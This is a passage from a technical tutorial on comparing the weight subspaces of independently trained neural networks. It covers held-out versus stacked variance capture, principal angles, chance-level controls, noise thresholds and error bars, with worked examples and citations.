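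*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, mostly trained on different tasks, and reported that models of the same architecture share low-dimensional subspaces layer by layer. Its algorithm compresses the rows or columns of the weight matrices, or both, but not the axis of models, so the M − 1 limit does not apply. The length of a row still limits the number of possible directions. For convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, the paper treats each filter's grid of weights for one input channel as a separate row. A 3-by-3 grid has nine numbers, so nine directions capture all the variance even if the weights are random.

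### A four-dimensional example

Suppose three runs each have two units and four inputs, and let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the directions of the inputs.

- Run A has units e₁ and e₂.
- Run B has units (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2.
- Run C has units e₃ and e₄.

For run A, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0 and 0. Run B has the same WᵀW. Its first unit contributes ½ to the entry for inputs 1 and 2 and its second contributes −½, so that entry is zero. The sum for A and B has diagonal entries 2, 2, 0 and 0, so two directions capture the entire total of 4, and the stacked variance capture at k = 2 is 1.0. But the best match between their units has a cosine of only 0.71, as in the earlier three-dimensional example, so a matching rule that required at least 0.8 would give a unit match rate of zero.

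For run C, the diagonal entries of WᵀW are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Stacking A with C gives 1, 1, 1 and 1, so two directions capture 2 of the total of 4. The score is 0.5 even though the runs share no directions, because two directions can cover one run completely, and that run contains half of the squared weights. For M such runs, the same reasoning gives a score of 1/M.

### Held-out variance capture

The stacked score is hard to interpret because each run helps to choose the directions that are then measured on it. Held-out variance capture avoids this by estimating the subspace from some runs and measuring it on another. Let V_a be the matrix whose k columns are the top singular directions of run a, and let P_a = V_aV_aᵀ, the matrix that projects onto their span. The held-out variance capture from run a to run s is

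tr(P_a W_sᵀW_s) / ‖W_s‖²,

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and ‖W_s‖² is the sum of the squared weights of run s. The numerator is the squared length that remains after projecting every row of W_s onto the subspace of run a. Gerasimov and colleagues use the same measure to compare sparse autoencoder decoders from different seeds. In the example above, the score from A to B is 1.0, and the score from A to C is 0.

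The result can depend on which run supplies the subspace. Suppose A has 90% of its squared weights along e₁ and 10% along e₂, while B has 40% along e₁ and 60% along e₂. At k = 1, A's leading direction is e₁, which captures 40% of B's squared weights. B's leading direction is e₂, which captures only 10% of A's. A comparison of two runs should therefore include both values.

With more than two runs, a leave-one-run-out version uses the data better. For each run s, it stacks the other runs, takes the top k singular directions of that stack, and measures them on run s. The M scores are not independent, since any two of them use mostly the same runs, so the usual standard error formula does not apply.

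Leaving a run out of the stack can never raise that run's score. Let P be the projection onto the best k-dimensional subspace for the full stack, and Q the projection onto the best one for the stack without run s. Q captures at least as much of the remaining runs as P does. If Q also captured more of run s, it would capture more of the full stack than P, which is impossible. The stacked score is the average of what P captures of each run, so it is at least as high as the leave-one-run-out average at the same k.

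Kaushik and colleagues made a similar comparison using accuracy. They took nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained from scratch on different datasets, and replaced the convolutional weights of five of them with projections onto a shared subspace. The original models had an average accuracy of 81.00%.

| Share of variance used to set k | Accuracy with the target model in the stack | Accuracy with the target model left out |
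|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

Leaving out the target model lowered accuracy by 6 points at the 60% threshold and had no effect at 95%. The small gaps at high thresholds are weak evidence of a shared subspace, because the rows here are single filter grids, most of them very short, and a subspace that keeps nearly all the dimensions of such a short row will fit almost any model. The lower thresholds are a harder test, and the held-out models still kept much of their accuracy there.

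An average can also hide disagreement between groups of runs. With A, B and C all in the example, leaving out C gives the plane of e₁ and e₂, which captures none of C. Leaving out A gives a stack of B and C with four equal singular values, so any two-dimensional subspace is a valid choice and A's score could be anything from 0 to 1. The pairwise scores are unambiguous here, and they show that A and B agree while C shares nothing with either. A table of pairwise scores is therefore a useful addition to the leave-one-run-out average.

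### Principal angles and the two scores

Principal angles describe how two subspaces are placed relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle, up to the kth, is the smallest angle between unit vectors that are perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspace. If the rows of each matrix, W_A and W_B, are orthonormal (of length one and perpendicular to each other), the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of W_AW_Bᵀ.

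For two such runs with k units each, both scores follow from the angles. Rotating the units within a run doesn't change either score, so we can replace the units of A with the principal vectors a₁, …, a_k and those of B with b₁, …, b_k. Each aᵢ is perpendicular to every bⱼ with j ≠ i, so the stack splits into k separate pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ).

Consider one pair of vectors at an angle θ. The direction that captures the most of both lies halfway between them, at an angle of θ/2 from each. It captures 2cos²(θ/2), which equals 1 + cos θ. The perpendicular direction in the same plane captures the remaining 1 − cos θ. Since 1 + cos θ is never less than 1 and 1 − cos θ is never more than 1, the k halfway directions are a best choice for the stack. The total squared length is 2k, so

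stacked variance capture = (1 + mean cos θ)/2.

For the held-out score, project each bᵢ onto the subspace of A. What remains has length cos θᵢ. Averaging the squares gives

held-out variance capture = mean cos² θ.

The table shows both scores when all k angles are equal.

| Angle between the subspaces | Stacked score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.85 | 0.50 |
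| 60° | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At 45 degrees, half of each run's squared weights lie outside the other run's subspace, but the stacked score is 0.85, which a reader could mistake for strong agreement. The held-out score should therefore be the main result, since it gives the share of one run's squared weights that other runs predict. Once the held-out score has shown that the runs share a subspace, the stacked SVD is the best source for the shared basis because it uses every run.

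Different sets of principal angles can still give the same held-out score. With k = 2, angles of 0 and 90 degrees give 0.50, and so do two angles of 45 degrees. The runs share one direction exactly and the other not at all in the first case, but partly agree on both directions in the second. Listing the angles distinguishes the two cases.

Trained weight matrices do not have orthonormal rows, so these formulas do not apply to them directly, but they do apply once each run's weights are replaced with their top k singular directions. Statisticians use this approach to look for patterns common to several datasets. *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (2015) stacks the bases of two datasets, converts the singular values of the stack into principal angles, and counts a direction as shared if its angle is below a bound that depends on the noise. *Angle-based joint and individual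 variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to more than two datasets.

### Scaling the runs

Without scaling, a run with large weights can dominate the stack. If every weight in run C of the example were ten times larger, its squared weights would add up to 200, against 2 for run A. The two directions of C would then capture 200/202 of the stack, giving a stacked score of 99% for two runs that share nothing. Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm brings the score back to 0.5. The held-out score for a single pair of runs needs no scaling because it already divides by ‖W_s‖², but scaling does matter when several runs determine the subspace together.

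There is no agreed rule for scaling the matrices before stacking them. Feng and colleagues note that earlier methods divide each dataset by its Frobenius norm or its largest singular value, without a consistent criterion. In their test, the values in two datasets differed by almost four orders of magnitude, and an SVD of the plain stack did not give a meaningful joint analysis. Their method stacks bases instead of the original data, which avoids the choice of scaling rule. When runs differ only in their seeds, the norms will often be close, so the rule may make little difference. It matters more when one run trained for longer or with different weight decay.

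Stacking bases, which Baharav and colleagues call SVD-Stack, also counts every retained direction in a run equally, however heavily the run uses it. Stacking the scaled weights keeps those differences. Baharav and colleagues found that when all matrices have the same size and signal strength, stacking the data recovers a shared direction hidden in noise at least as accurately as SVD-Stack. For example, with five square matrices of signal strength 0.9, slightly below the threshold of 1 for detecting the signal in any one of them, their formula gives a squared cosine of 0.56 between the true direction and the one found by stacking the data, compared with 0 for SVD-Stack.

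Without weighting, either stacking the data or stacking the bases can work better when signal strengths differ. With the best possible weights, stacking the data is always at least as good if the matrices share the subspace exactly, but stacking the bases generally works better if their subspaces are strongly misaligned. These results assume independent noise in every entry, which training does not guarantee. If the two methods give different results for a set of runs, the runs probably contain similar directions with different strengths.

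Bases also help when weights are defined only up to an invertible map. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, stores its change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Kaushik and colleagues point out that BR and R⁻¹A give the same product for any invertible R, so their analysis of 500 LoRA adapters describes the stored factors as well as the changes they produce. As in the linear autoencoder, replacing A with R⁻¹A leaves the full span of its rows unchanged, so a basis for that span gives the same projection for every R.

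Row lengths raise a similar issue. Rescaling a ReLU unit can leave the network's function unchanged, but doubling its input weights quadruples their sum of squares. Scaling each row to length one removes this effect. In the earlier example with units (3, 0) and (4, 5), the top direction then captures 81% instead of 90%. However, scaling also makes a unit with tiny, mostly random weights count as much as one that contributes most to the network's output. Since both versions take little compute, it is sensible to run both and see whether the conclusion changes.

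### Centring

The weights of independent runs are usually better left uncentred, but it helps to know how much of the score comes from a direction that all units share, such as overall brightness in the first layer of an image classifier. Centring a stack of N rows with average row μ lowers the total sum of squares by N‖μ‖². If that is a large share of the total, the uncentred score mostly reflects one common direction, and the centred score is worth reporting too. For a held-out score, the average row must be computed only from the other runs.

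Models that start from the same weights need a different correction. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 5% of its norm, the squared norm of the change is 0.25% of the squared norm of the starting weights. An uncentred comparison of two such models therefore shows almost perfect agreement, whatever they learned. Subtracting the starting weights from each model leaves only the changes. Subtracting the average matrix across models, position by position, also removes the shared starting weights. Averaging makes no sense for independent runs, because the units at the same position are unrelated.

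Kaushik and colleagues centre their weights, but the simplest version of their algorithm subtracts one average row from every row of every model. This removes only a small part of a common starting matrix, because the differences between its rows remain. Many of their roughly 500 vision models have names that begin with the name of the same public pretrained model, which suggests that they started from the same weights. For those models, a high score may partly reflect the shared start. Their classifiers and 3D shape models trained from scratch do not have this problem.

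Centring also matters for flattened stacks, as an exchange on an online forum illustrates. One participant trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 steps. They then took the SVD of 400 randomly chosen gradients and counted the singular values larger than 10% of the largest. The average count over ten repetitions was 92.5, or 4.6% of 2,000, which looked very low. Another participant asked whether they had subtracted the mean before the SVD, since otherwise the first component was probably just the mean. The first participant agreed to add this step.

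The mean affects the count because the cut-off depends on the largest singular value. Suppose each of 400 gradients is the sum of a common vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors perpendicular. Without centring, the largest singular value is about 40 and the other 399 equal 1, so only one exceeds the 10% cut-off. After centring, there are 399 equal singular values and all exceed the cut-off, so the same gradients appear to have 399 important directions instead of one. The percentage in the forum post was too low for another reason. A stack of 400 gradients has at most 400 nonzero singular values, so 92.5 is 23% of the possible number, not 4.6%.

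### Choosing k

Variance capture always rises with k and reaches 100% once the subspace includes every direction that the weights use, so a score is meaningless without its k. One common rule, used by Kaushik and colleagues, is to take the smallest k that captures a chosen share of the variance. The stacked score at that k then only repeats the chosen share. With a 90% threshold, it will be at least 90% for any set of networks, including untrained ones. The informative results under such a rule are k relative to d and the held-out score at that k.

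Plotting the whole curve is safer than choosing a single point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) does this for the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter language model. The top ten singular values of each layer's difference explained only 10 to 19% of the variance, and even the top 20% of directions explained no more than 80% for any type of weight matrix. The curve also shows that attention matrices concentrate their variance in fewer directions than feedforward matrices, which a single score would not have revealed. For several runs, the most useful plot shows the stacked score, the held-out score and the share of each run's variance captured by its own top k directions on the same axes. That share is the highest value the held-out score could reach.

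If a comparison needs a single k, it is best set just before a large drop in the singular values. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a perturbation bound that Kaushik and colleagues use in their analysis, shows how large the drop needs to be. Let S be the matrix whose top k eigenvectors define the subspace, such as the average of WᵀW over runs, and let γ be the gap between its kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. If noise changes S by an amount ε (the largest singular value of the change), then the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces is at most 2ε/γ. With ε = 0.005 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.2, so the angle is at most about 12 degrees. With the same ε and a gap of 0.01, the bound is 1, which does not restrict the angle.

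When a spectrum has no clear drop, the effective rank shows roughly how many directions the matrix uses. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Two equal singular values give exactly 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. Gerasimov and colleagues use this measure to compare the dimensions of different groups of SAE latents. The effective rank does not show where the gaps between singular values are, so it can suggest a range for k but does not guarantee a stable subspace at any particular value.

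Any rule for choosing k should not use the held-out run. Trying every k and keeping the one with the best held-out score would bring back some of the bias that holding out a run removes. Researchers can instead choose k using only the runs in the stack, or fix a few values of k before training.

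## What score counts as high: chance levels, ceilings and noise

A held-out variance capture of 0.30 may be strong evidence of a shared subspace or no evidence at all, depending on the score that unrelated runs would get (the chance level) and the highest score that the held-out run allows (the ceiling). Both vary with the number of inputs, the number of units and k.

### What a random subspace captures

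A k-dimensional subspace with a uniformly random orientation captures, on average, k/d of the squared weights of any matrix W with d inputs. If P is the projection onto the subspace, a unit vector v keeps a squared length of vᵀPv. Because every orientation is equally likely, the average of vᵀPv is the same for every v. Over d perpendicular unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to the trace of P, which is k, so each averages k/d. This applies to every row of W and therefore to the whole matrix, whatever its singular values. For 10 of 512 dimensions, the chance level is 2.0%.

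The scores of individual random subspaces vary most around this average when all the rows of W point the same way. The standard deviation for 10 of 512 dimensions is then about 0.9 percentage points, and it is smaller when the weights spread over many directions. A random subspace would reach even a held-out score of 5% less than 1% of the time.

Chance levels can also be very high. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, measured how the final weights of a small digit classifier depend on its initial weights. Training left about 3,000 of the 4,810 directions in weight space almost unchanged, and they compared the subspace spanned by these directions between random initialisations. Two random 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space capture 62% of each other on average. They must share at least 1,190 dimensions, because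 3,000 + 3,000 exceeds 4,810 by that amount. Belrose and Scherlis therefore plotted the overlap with a random subspace as a baseline, and the overlap between runs was much higher.

The chance level also depends on the measure. Belrose and Scherlis report the mean cosine of the principal angles, while held-out variance capture corresponds to the mean squared cosine. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine is 2%, but the mean cosine is about 12%.

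### Why the top directions of noise capture more

The stacked score has a higher chance level because the SVD picks the directions that capture the most squared weight in the same weights used to compute the score. Suppose the stack has N = Mn rows, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Some directions still receive more squared weight than others by chance, and the SVD finds them. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, when N and d are both large, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX, divided by the mean of all d eigenvalues, lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/N.

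With 512 inputs and 2,048 stacked rows, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the largest eigenvalue is about 1.5² = 2.25 times the mean. The top direction of pure noise captures 0.44% of the squared weights, compared with 0.20% for a random direction. Averaging the law over the top ten eigenvalues gives the chance levels below for four runs with 512 units each.

| Score at k = 10 for four runs of pure noise | Largest eigenvalue relative to the mean | Variance capture |
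|---|---|---|
| Held-out: directions from the other three runs | Not relevant | 2.0% |
| Stacked: directions from all four runs | 2.25 | 4.2% |
| Each run measured with its own top directions | 4 | 7.2% |

The held-out score stays at k/d because the other runs' directions are independent of the noise in the held-out run. The gap between the scores widens when there are few units per input. For two runs with 64 units each and 512 inputs, γ is 4 and the largest eigenvalue is nine times the mean, so the top ten directions of pure noise capture about 16% of the stack.

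Most random initialisations satisfy the law's assumptions, but trained weights do not, so the chance level for trained weights has to come from controls that share more of the real runs' structure.

### Four controls

| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The layer's shape and initialisation | The SVD found lucky directions in random weights |
| Each run rotated at random | Each run's singular values | Each run uses few directions, but not the same ones |
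| Random subspaces that follow the inputs' covariance | The directions in which the inputs vary | The inputs leave few directions to choose from |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture and optimiser | The directions would appear whatever the task |

Untrained weights are the easiest control to run, and they also help catch programming errors, since their score should agree with the Marchenko–Pastur law. But when training concentrates each run's weights in a few directions, the score can be well above this control even if the runs have no directions in common. Suppose training has reduced each of four runs to a single direction, and the four directions are perpendicular. The stacked score is then 25% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 4, far above the score for untrained weights.

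Random rotation corrects this by multiplying each W on the right by its own random d-by-d rotation, which keeps the run's singular values but removes any relation between its directions and those of other runs. In the example, the rotated runs also score 100% at k = 4, so the real score is not evidence of sharing. For the held-out score, the average over rotations is always k/d, and the simulation is needed only to estimate the spread around it. Kaushik and colleagues plot a similar reference curve for models with independent subspaces, and their real models concentrate the variance in far fewer components.

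Repeating the rotation many times gives a p-value. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute one for activations by shuffling the examples in one network so that they no longer correspond to those in the other. If b of K shuffles or rotations score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (1 + b)/(K + 1), so 999 repetitions can give a value as low as 0.001. Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix would be useless because the rows are units and WᵀW does not depend on their order.

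Gröger and colleagues also identify two ways in which chance can produce an apparent trend. First, for measures such as CKA, the chance level rises with the width of the layer relative to the number of examples, so wider networks appear more alike. Variance capture in weights has the opposite bias, because its chance level, k/d, falls as d grows. Second, if researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, deeper networks will score higher even without any real similarity, because they have more pairs to compare. The control must then also take the best match in every shuffle or rotation. After these corrections, most of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared for global measures, though not for measures of which examples are close neighbours.

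Low-dimensional inputs need a control other than random rotation. Every gradient for a first layer is a sum of inputs, so the weights tend to lie in the directions in which the inputs vary. If the inputs occupy only 20 of 512 dimensions, weight decay has removed all weights outside them, and each run learns a random ten-dimensional subspace of those 20, the expected held-out score is 50%. Random rotation in all 512 dimensions would put the chance level at 2%, making a score of 50% look like strong agreement.

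Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. Elsayed and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, asked whether monkeys' neurons used different subspaces for preparing a reach and for carrying it out. They drew 10,000 random subspaces that followed the overall covariance of the recorded activity, so directions with more variance were more likely to be included. The real subspaces overlapped significantly less than the random ones. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses 1,000 such subspaces in the same way. For neural network weights, the random subspaces can follow the covariance of the layer's inputs. The p-value then comes from the share of random subspaces that score at least as high as the real runs.

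Training on shuffled labels separates the effect of the task from the effects of everything else. In Belrose and Scherlis's experiment, the subspace that training left unchanged was similar with true and shuffled labels, but it almost disappeared when white noise replaced the images. That subspace therefore depends mainly on the inputs. Comparing shuffled-label runs with each other shows whether stability requires a real task, and comparing them with normal runs shows whether the task changes which directions are stable. The answers can differ. In Guth and Ménard's *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), networks trained on random labels resembled each other much more than they resembled networks trained on true labels.

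Each shuffled-label run also needs its own initial weights, because sharing them may raise the score. Training on shuffled labels usually takes longer, because the network has to memorise them. Guth and Ménard quadrupled the training time, so their control differs from normal training in both labels and training time.

### The ceiling and a normalised score

No k-dimensional subspace can capture more of a run than the run's own top k directions do. This ceiling makes it possible to place a held-out score on a scale from chance to the best possible value:

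normalised score = (held-out score − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level).

Whether a held-out score of 0.30 is high depends on how much the run's own top ten directions capture. If they capture 0.40 and the chance level is 0.02, the normalised score is 0.28/0.38, or 0.74, so the other runs' directions capture most of what any ten directions could. If they capture 0.95, the normalised score is only 0.28/0.93, or 0.30, because the run's weights are concentrated in ten directions that the other runs mostly miss.

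Elsayed and colleagues use a simpler index that divides by the ceiling without subtracting the chance level. Omitting the subtraction makes little difference for 10 of 512 dimensions but a large one for 256, where the chance level is 50%. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* describes two cases where this index is misleading. It is always 1 when k equals the full number of dimensions, and when k is 1 it can be low because the leading directions differ, even if the datasets share other directions. Subtracting the chance level does not fix the problem for the largest values of k, because the ceiling and the chance level are then both close to 1 and the normalised score is close to 0/0.

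The ceiling is usually too high. A run's top directions fit both its learned structure and its noise, so in the table above they capture 7.2% of pure noise, while another run's directions capture 2.0%. Even two runs whose units were drawn at random from the same distribution would therefore score below 1.

Guth and Ménard use a ceiling that allows for this. Their score compares two matrices C₁ and C₂, which are versions of each run's WᵀW after a correction for noise:

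cos(C₁, C₂) = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₊ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂),

where ‖·‖₊ is the sum of the singular values. The score is 1 when the matrices are proportional and 0 when they have no directions in common, and it requires no choice of k. For two runs with orthonormal rows and no correction, it equals the mean cosine of the principal angles. The chance level is the score between C₁ and a randomly rotated copy of it. For the ceiling, Guth and Ménard generate a new layer with the same number of units, drawing each unit's weights at random with covariance C₁ plus the initial noise. They then estimate its C in the usual way and compare it with C₁. A normalised score of 1 means that two runs agree as well as two samples of units from one distribution would.

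### When noise hides a shared direction

A direction that every run shares can be real and still be invisible to the SVD. Statisticians study this with the spiked covariance model, in which the data have variance 1 in every direction except a few, called spikes, where the variance is larger. Consider one spike with variance ℓ along a direction v. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, summarise what happens as the number of rows and columns grows with γ fixed:

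- If ℓ is at most 1 + √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise, (1 + √γ)², and the top singular direction becomes perpendicular to v.
- If ℓ is greater than 1 + √γ, the largest eigenvalue is ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1), and the squared cosine between the top singular direction and v is (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still uses these formulas as the standard benchmark. For 2,048 rows and 512 inputs, γ is 0.25 and the threshold is 1.5. A direction with 40% more variance than the others falls below this threshold, so it can't be detected in the top singular direction. A direction with twice the variance of the others produces an eigenvalue of 2.5, but the squared cosine between it and the direction the SVD finds is only 0.6.

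*Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below the threshold, no method can reliably detect the spike or estimate its direction better than chance when v is equally likely to point anywhere. Extra knowledge can help, for instance that v involves only a few inputs, and so can more runs. With 512 units and 512 inputs, the threshold falls from 2 for one run to 1.5 for four and 1.25 for 16. A chance-level score from a few narrow layers is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction.

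### Eigenvalue shrinkage

The formula for the largest eigenvalue shows that noise inflates it, from 2 to 2.5 in the example. Shrinkage reverses this. Guth and Ménard scale the weights so that the initial noise has variance 1, set γ to the number of inputs divided by the number of units, and replace each eigenvalue λ with

(λ − 1 − γ)/2 + √( ((λ + 1 − γ)/2)² − λ )

if λ is above (1 + √γ)², and with zero otherwise. This is the inverse of the formula for the inflated eigenvalue, minus the 1 that noise contributes in every direction. With γ = 0.25, an eigenvalue of 2.5 becomes 0.625 + √0.140625 = 1, which is the true excess of 2 over 1. An eigenvalue of 2.2 becomes zero because it lies below 2.25, the edge of the noise.

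Shrinkage corrects the size of an eigenvalue but not the direction of its eigenvector, which still has a squared cosine of 0.6 with the true one. The best correction therefore depends on how the error is measured, and Donoho and colleagues show that it varies widely across the 26 error measures they analyse. Inverting the formula is best for minimising the largest singular value of the error. To minimise the sum of squared errors, the estimate in the example should be 1.6 instead of 2, because part of the estimated component points the wrong way.

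The scaling step also works only if the initial noise survives training. Guth and Ménard trained without weight decay, so the random starting weights remained alongside the learned ones. Weight decay can remove almost all of this noise, and a threshold based on the initial variance would then be far too high and delete learned directions. Baharav and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from the data instead. Their method subtracts the leading r components from the n × d matrix and divides the remaining sum of squares by nd − r(n + d − r), the degrees of freedom left after fitting those components.

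### Stacking before or after the SVD

The detection threshold explains why, in the earlier five-matrix example, stacking first found a shared direction that SVD-Stack (applying the SVD to each run first) missed. Baharav and colleagues model each run as a shared direction v plus noise, Xᵢ = θuᵢvᵀ + Eᵢ, where uᵢ holds each unit's relative weight on v and θ is the signal strength. The entries of Eᵢ are independent, with mean zero, variance 1/d and a bounded fourth moment, and the number of units per input approaches a constant c.

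If M runs have the same θ and c, the squared cosine between v and the estimated direction is

- 1 − (c + θ²)/(Mθ⁴ + θ²) for stacking first, if θ is above (c/M)^¼, and
- 1 − (c + θ²)/(Mθ⁴ + θ² − (M − 1)c) for applying the SVD to each run first, if θ is above c^¼.

Below its threshold, each method gives zero. For four runs with as many units as inputs (c = 1), the thresholds are 0.71 and 1, and the formulas give these values:

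| Signal θ | One run alone | SVD of each run first | Stacking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For θ = 0.8, θ² is 0.64 and θ⁴ is 0.41, so stacking gives 1 − 1.64/2.28 = 0.28. The spiked model gives the same result. The variance along v is 1 + θ²/c = 1.64 times the variance in other directions, both in a single run and in the stack. But stacking four runs lowers γ from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5, below the ratio of 1.64. Applying the SVD to each run first discards the signal before stacking can strengthen it.

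SVD-first does better than stacking when some runs have no signal. If two of the four runs have θ = 1.2 and the others are pure noise, stacking gives a squared cosine of 0.38 and SVD-first gives 0.47. Each additional run of pure noise lowers the value for stacking, and with nine runs in total stacking recovers none of the signal, while SVD-first stays at 0.47. Weighting the runs by signal strength, or dropping the noisy ones, removes stacking's disadvantage.

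SVD-first also does better for two runs with θ = 1.2 and perpendicular directions. It recovers each direction with a squared cosine of 0.31, compared with 0.02 for stacking, because stacking adds noise from each run but no signal for the other's direction. Runs that differ only in their seeds will often have similar signal strengths, so stacking first is a sensible default as long as the pairwise scores don't fall into separate groups.

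These results hold in the limit of large matrices. In simulations with few inputs, SVD-first found some signal even below its threshold, and this advantage faded slowly as d grew. Correlated noise is a more serious problem for trained networks. If low-dimensional inputs push the noise of every run towards the same directions, both methods will treat those directions as signal.

A held-out run can confirm a direction that the SVD of that run would miss. Baharav and colleagues show that v captures a squared length of c + θ² in a run, while a direction unrelated to v and chosen without using that run captures close to c. Suppose θ is 1.2 in one run and 0.8 in another, and c is 1. The SVD of the second run does not detect v. The top direction of the first run has a squared cosine of 0.31 with v, so it captures about 1 + 0.31 × 0.64 = 1.20 in the second run, compared with 1 by chance. With 512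 units, the standard deviation of the chance value is about 0.06, so 1.20 is roughly three standard deviations above chance.

### Small gaps between eigenvalues

A small gap between the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off can also make a subspace unstable. The Davis–Kahan bound given earlier limits only the largest principal angle. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that covers all k angles θᵢ together:

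√(Σ sin² θᵢ) ≤ 2 min(√k ‖Ŝ − S‖, ‖Ŝ − S‖_F) / (λ_k − λ_{k+1}),

where S is the matrix without noise, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are its eigenvalues, Ŝ is the estimate, ‖·‖ is the largest singular value and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Earlier versions of the theorem also required the estimated eigenvalues to be well separated from the true ones. A similar bound holds for the singular directions of a matrix that is not symmetric, with gaps between squared singular values.

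Squaring the bound and dividing by k shows that the mean squared cosine is at least 1 − 4ε²/g², where ε is ‖Ŝ − S‖ and g is the gap. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.005 and g = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.96.

A small example shows that the danger is not just a weakness of the bound. Let S be diagonal with entries 1.00 and 0.98, and let noise add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The top direction turns by 22.5 degrees. If the second entry were 0.50 instead, the same noise would turn it by about 1 degree. Noise on the diagonal of the original S can turn the top direction by 90 degrees, because subtracting 0.011 from the first entry and adding 0.011 to the second swaps their order. Two runs with the same underlying S could then have zero overlap at k = 1 and identical subspaces at k = 2.

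Gaps between neighbouring noise eigenvalues are always small. With 2,048 rows and 512 inputs, the 512 noise eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 times their mean, so neighbours differ by only 0.004 times the mean on average. If just six eigenvalues rise above the noise, a comparison at k = 20 includes 14 noise directions, which would change in any new set of runs. The resulting low agreement is not evidence that the runs learned different things.

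More runs reduce only part of the error. Kaushik and colleagues bound the error of a subspace estimated from T models trained on different tasks. One term of the bound falls as 1/√T, so going from 5 to 500 models makes it ten times smaller. The other depends on how accurately each model learned its own task, and adding models does not reduce it. Both terms are divided by the gap. Kaushik and colleagues note that the theorem covers only how well a shared subspace can be estimated and does not show that a low-dimensional one exists.

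### Error bars over runs

The ten pairs from five runs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in four of them. Suppose each pair's score is an overall average plus one random contribution from each of its two runs, with variance σ² per run. The mean over all pairs of M runs then has a variance of 4σ²/M, or 0.8σ² for five runs. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives an estimated variance of about 0.13σ² on average, so the standard error is about 2.4 times too small.

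The jackknife avoids this by leaving out whole runs:

1. Compute the mean score s over all pairs.
2. For each run i, drop every pair that includes it and compute the mean of the rest, sᵢ.
3. Multiply the sum of (sᵢ − s)² by (M − 1)/M and take the square root.

In the model above, the square of this standard error is exactly 4/M times the sample variance of the runs' contributions, as it should be. The method also works for leave-one-run-out scores if step 2 repeats the whole calculation, including the SVD, without run i.

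The bootstrap draws M runs with replacement and recomputes the mean each time. With five runs, about 96% of the samples contain some run more than once. Comparing a run with itself gives its ceiling score, so the calculation must leave out such pairs. Five runs also give only 126 different samples, which makes the ends of a bootstrap interval unreliable. With so few runs, it is safer to use the jackknife and a wider multiplier, which for a 95% interval from five runs is 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of 2.

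Resampling the units within a run measures how much the estimated subspace depends on which units the layer contains. Estimating how much the score would vary with new runs requires resampling the runs, and the estimate covers only the random choices that differed between them. If all five runs used the same data order, the interval does not cover runs with a different order.

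## Which weights can be stacked, and how to align hidden layers first

Stacking weight matrices makes sense only if column j corresponds to the same input in every run. In the first layer of an image classifier, column j always corresponds to the same pixel, and in the embedding matrix of a language model it always corresponds to the same token. The columns of a deeper layer correspond to the units of the layer below, which are arranged differently in each run. Scores for hidden layers of independently trained networks therefore mean little until the layers below have been aligned to common coordinates.

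| Weights | What a column stands for | What to do before stacking |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | A pixel or token | Nothing |
| Positions within a convolutional filter | A place in the filter's grid | Nothing |
| Any layer of copies fine-tuned from one parent | A unit inherited from the parent | Subtract the parent's weights |
| Hidden layer of independent runs | A unit of that run's previous layer | Align the previous layer's activations |

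Fine-tuned copies of the same parent share coordinates because they all start from the parent's weights. Training usually changes those weights only a little, so most units keep their roles. The rows of W never need aligning, because their order does not affect WᵀW.

### Identical networks that score at chance

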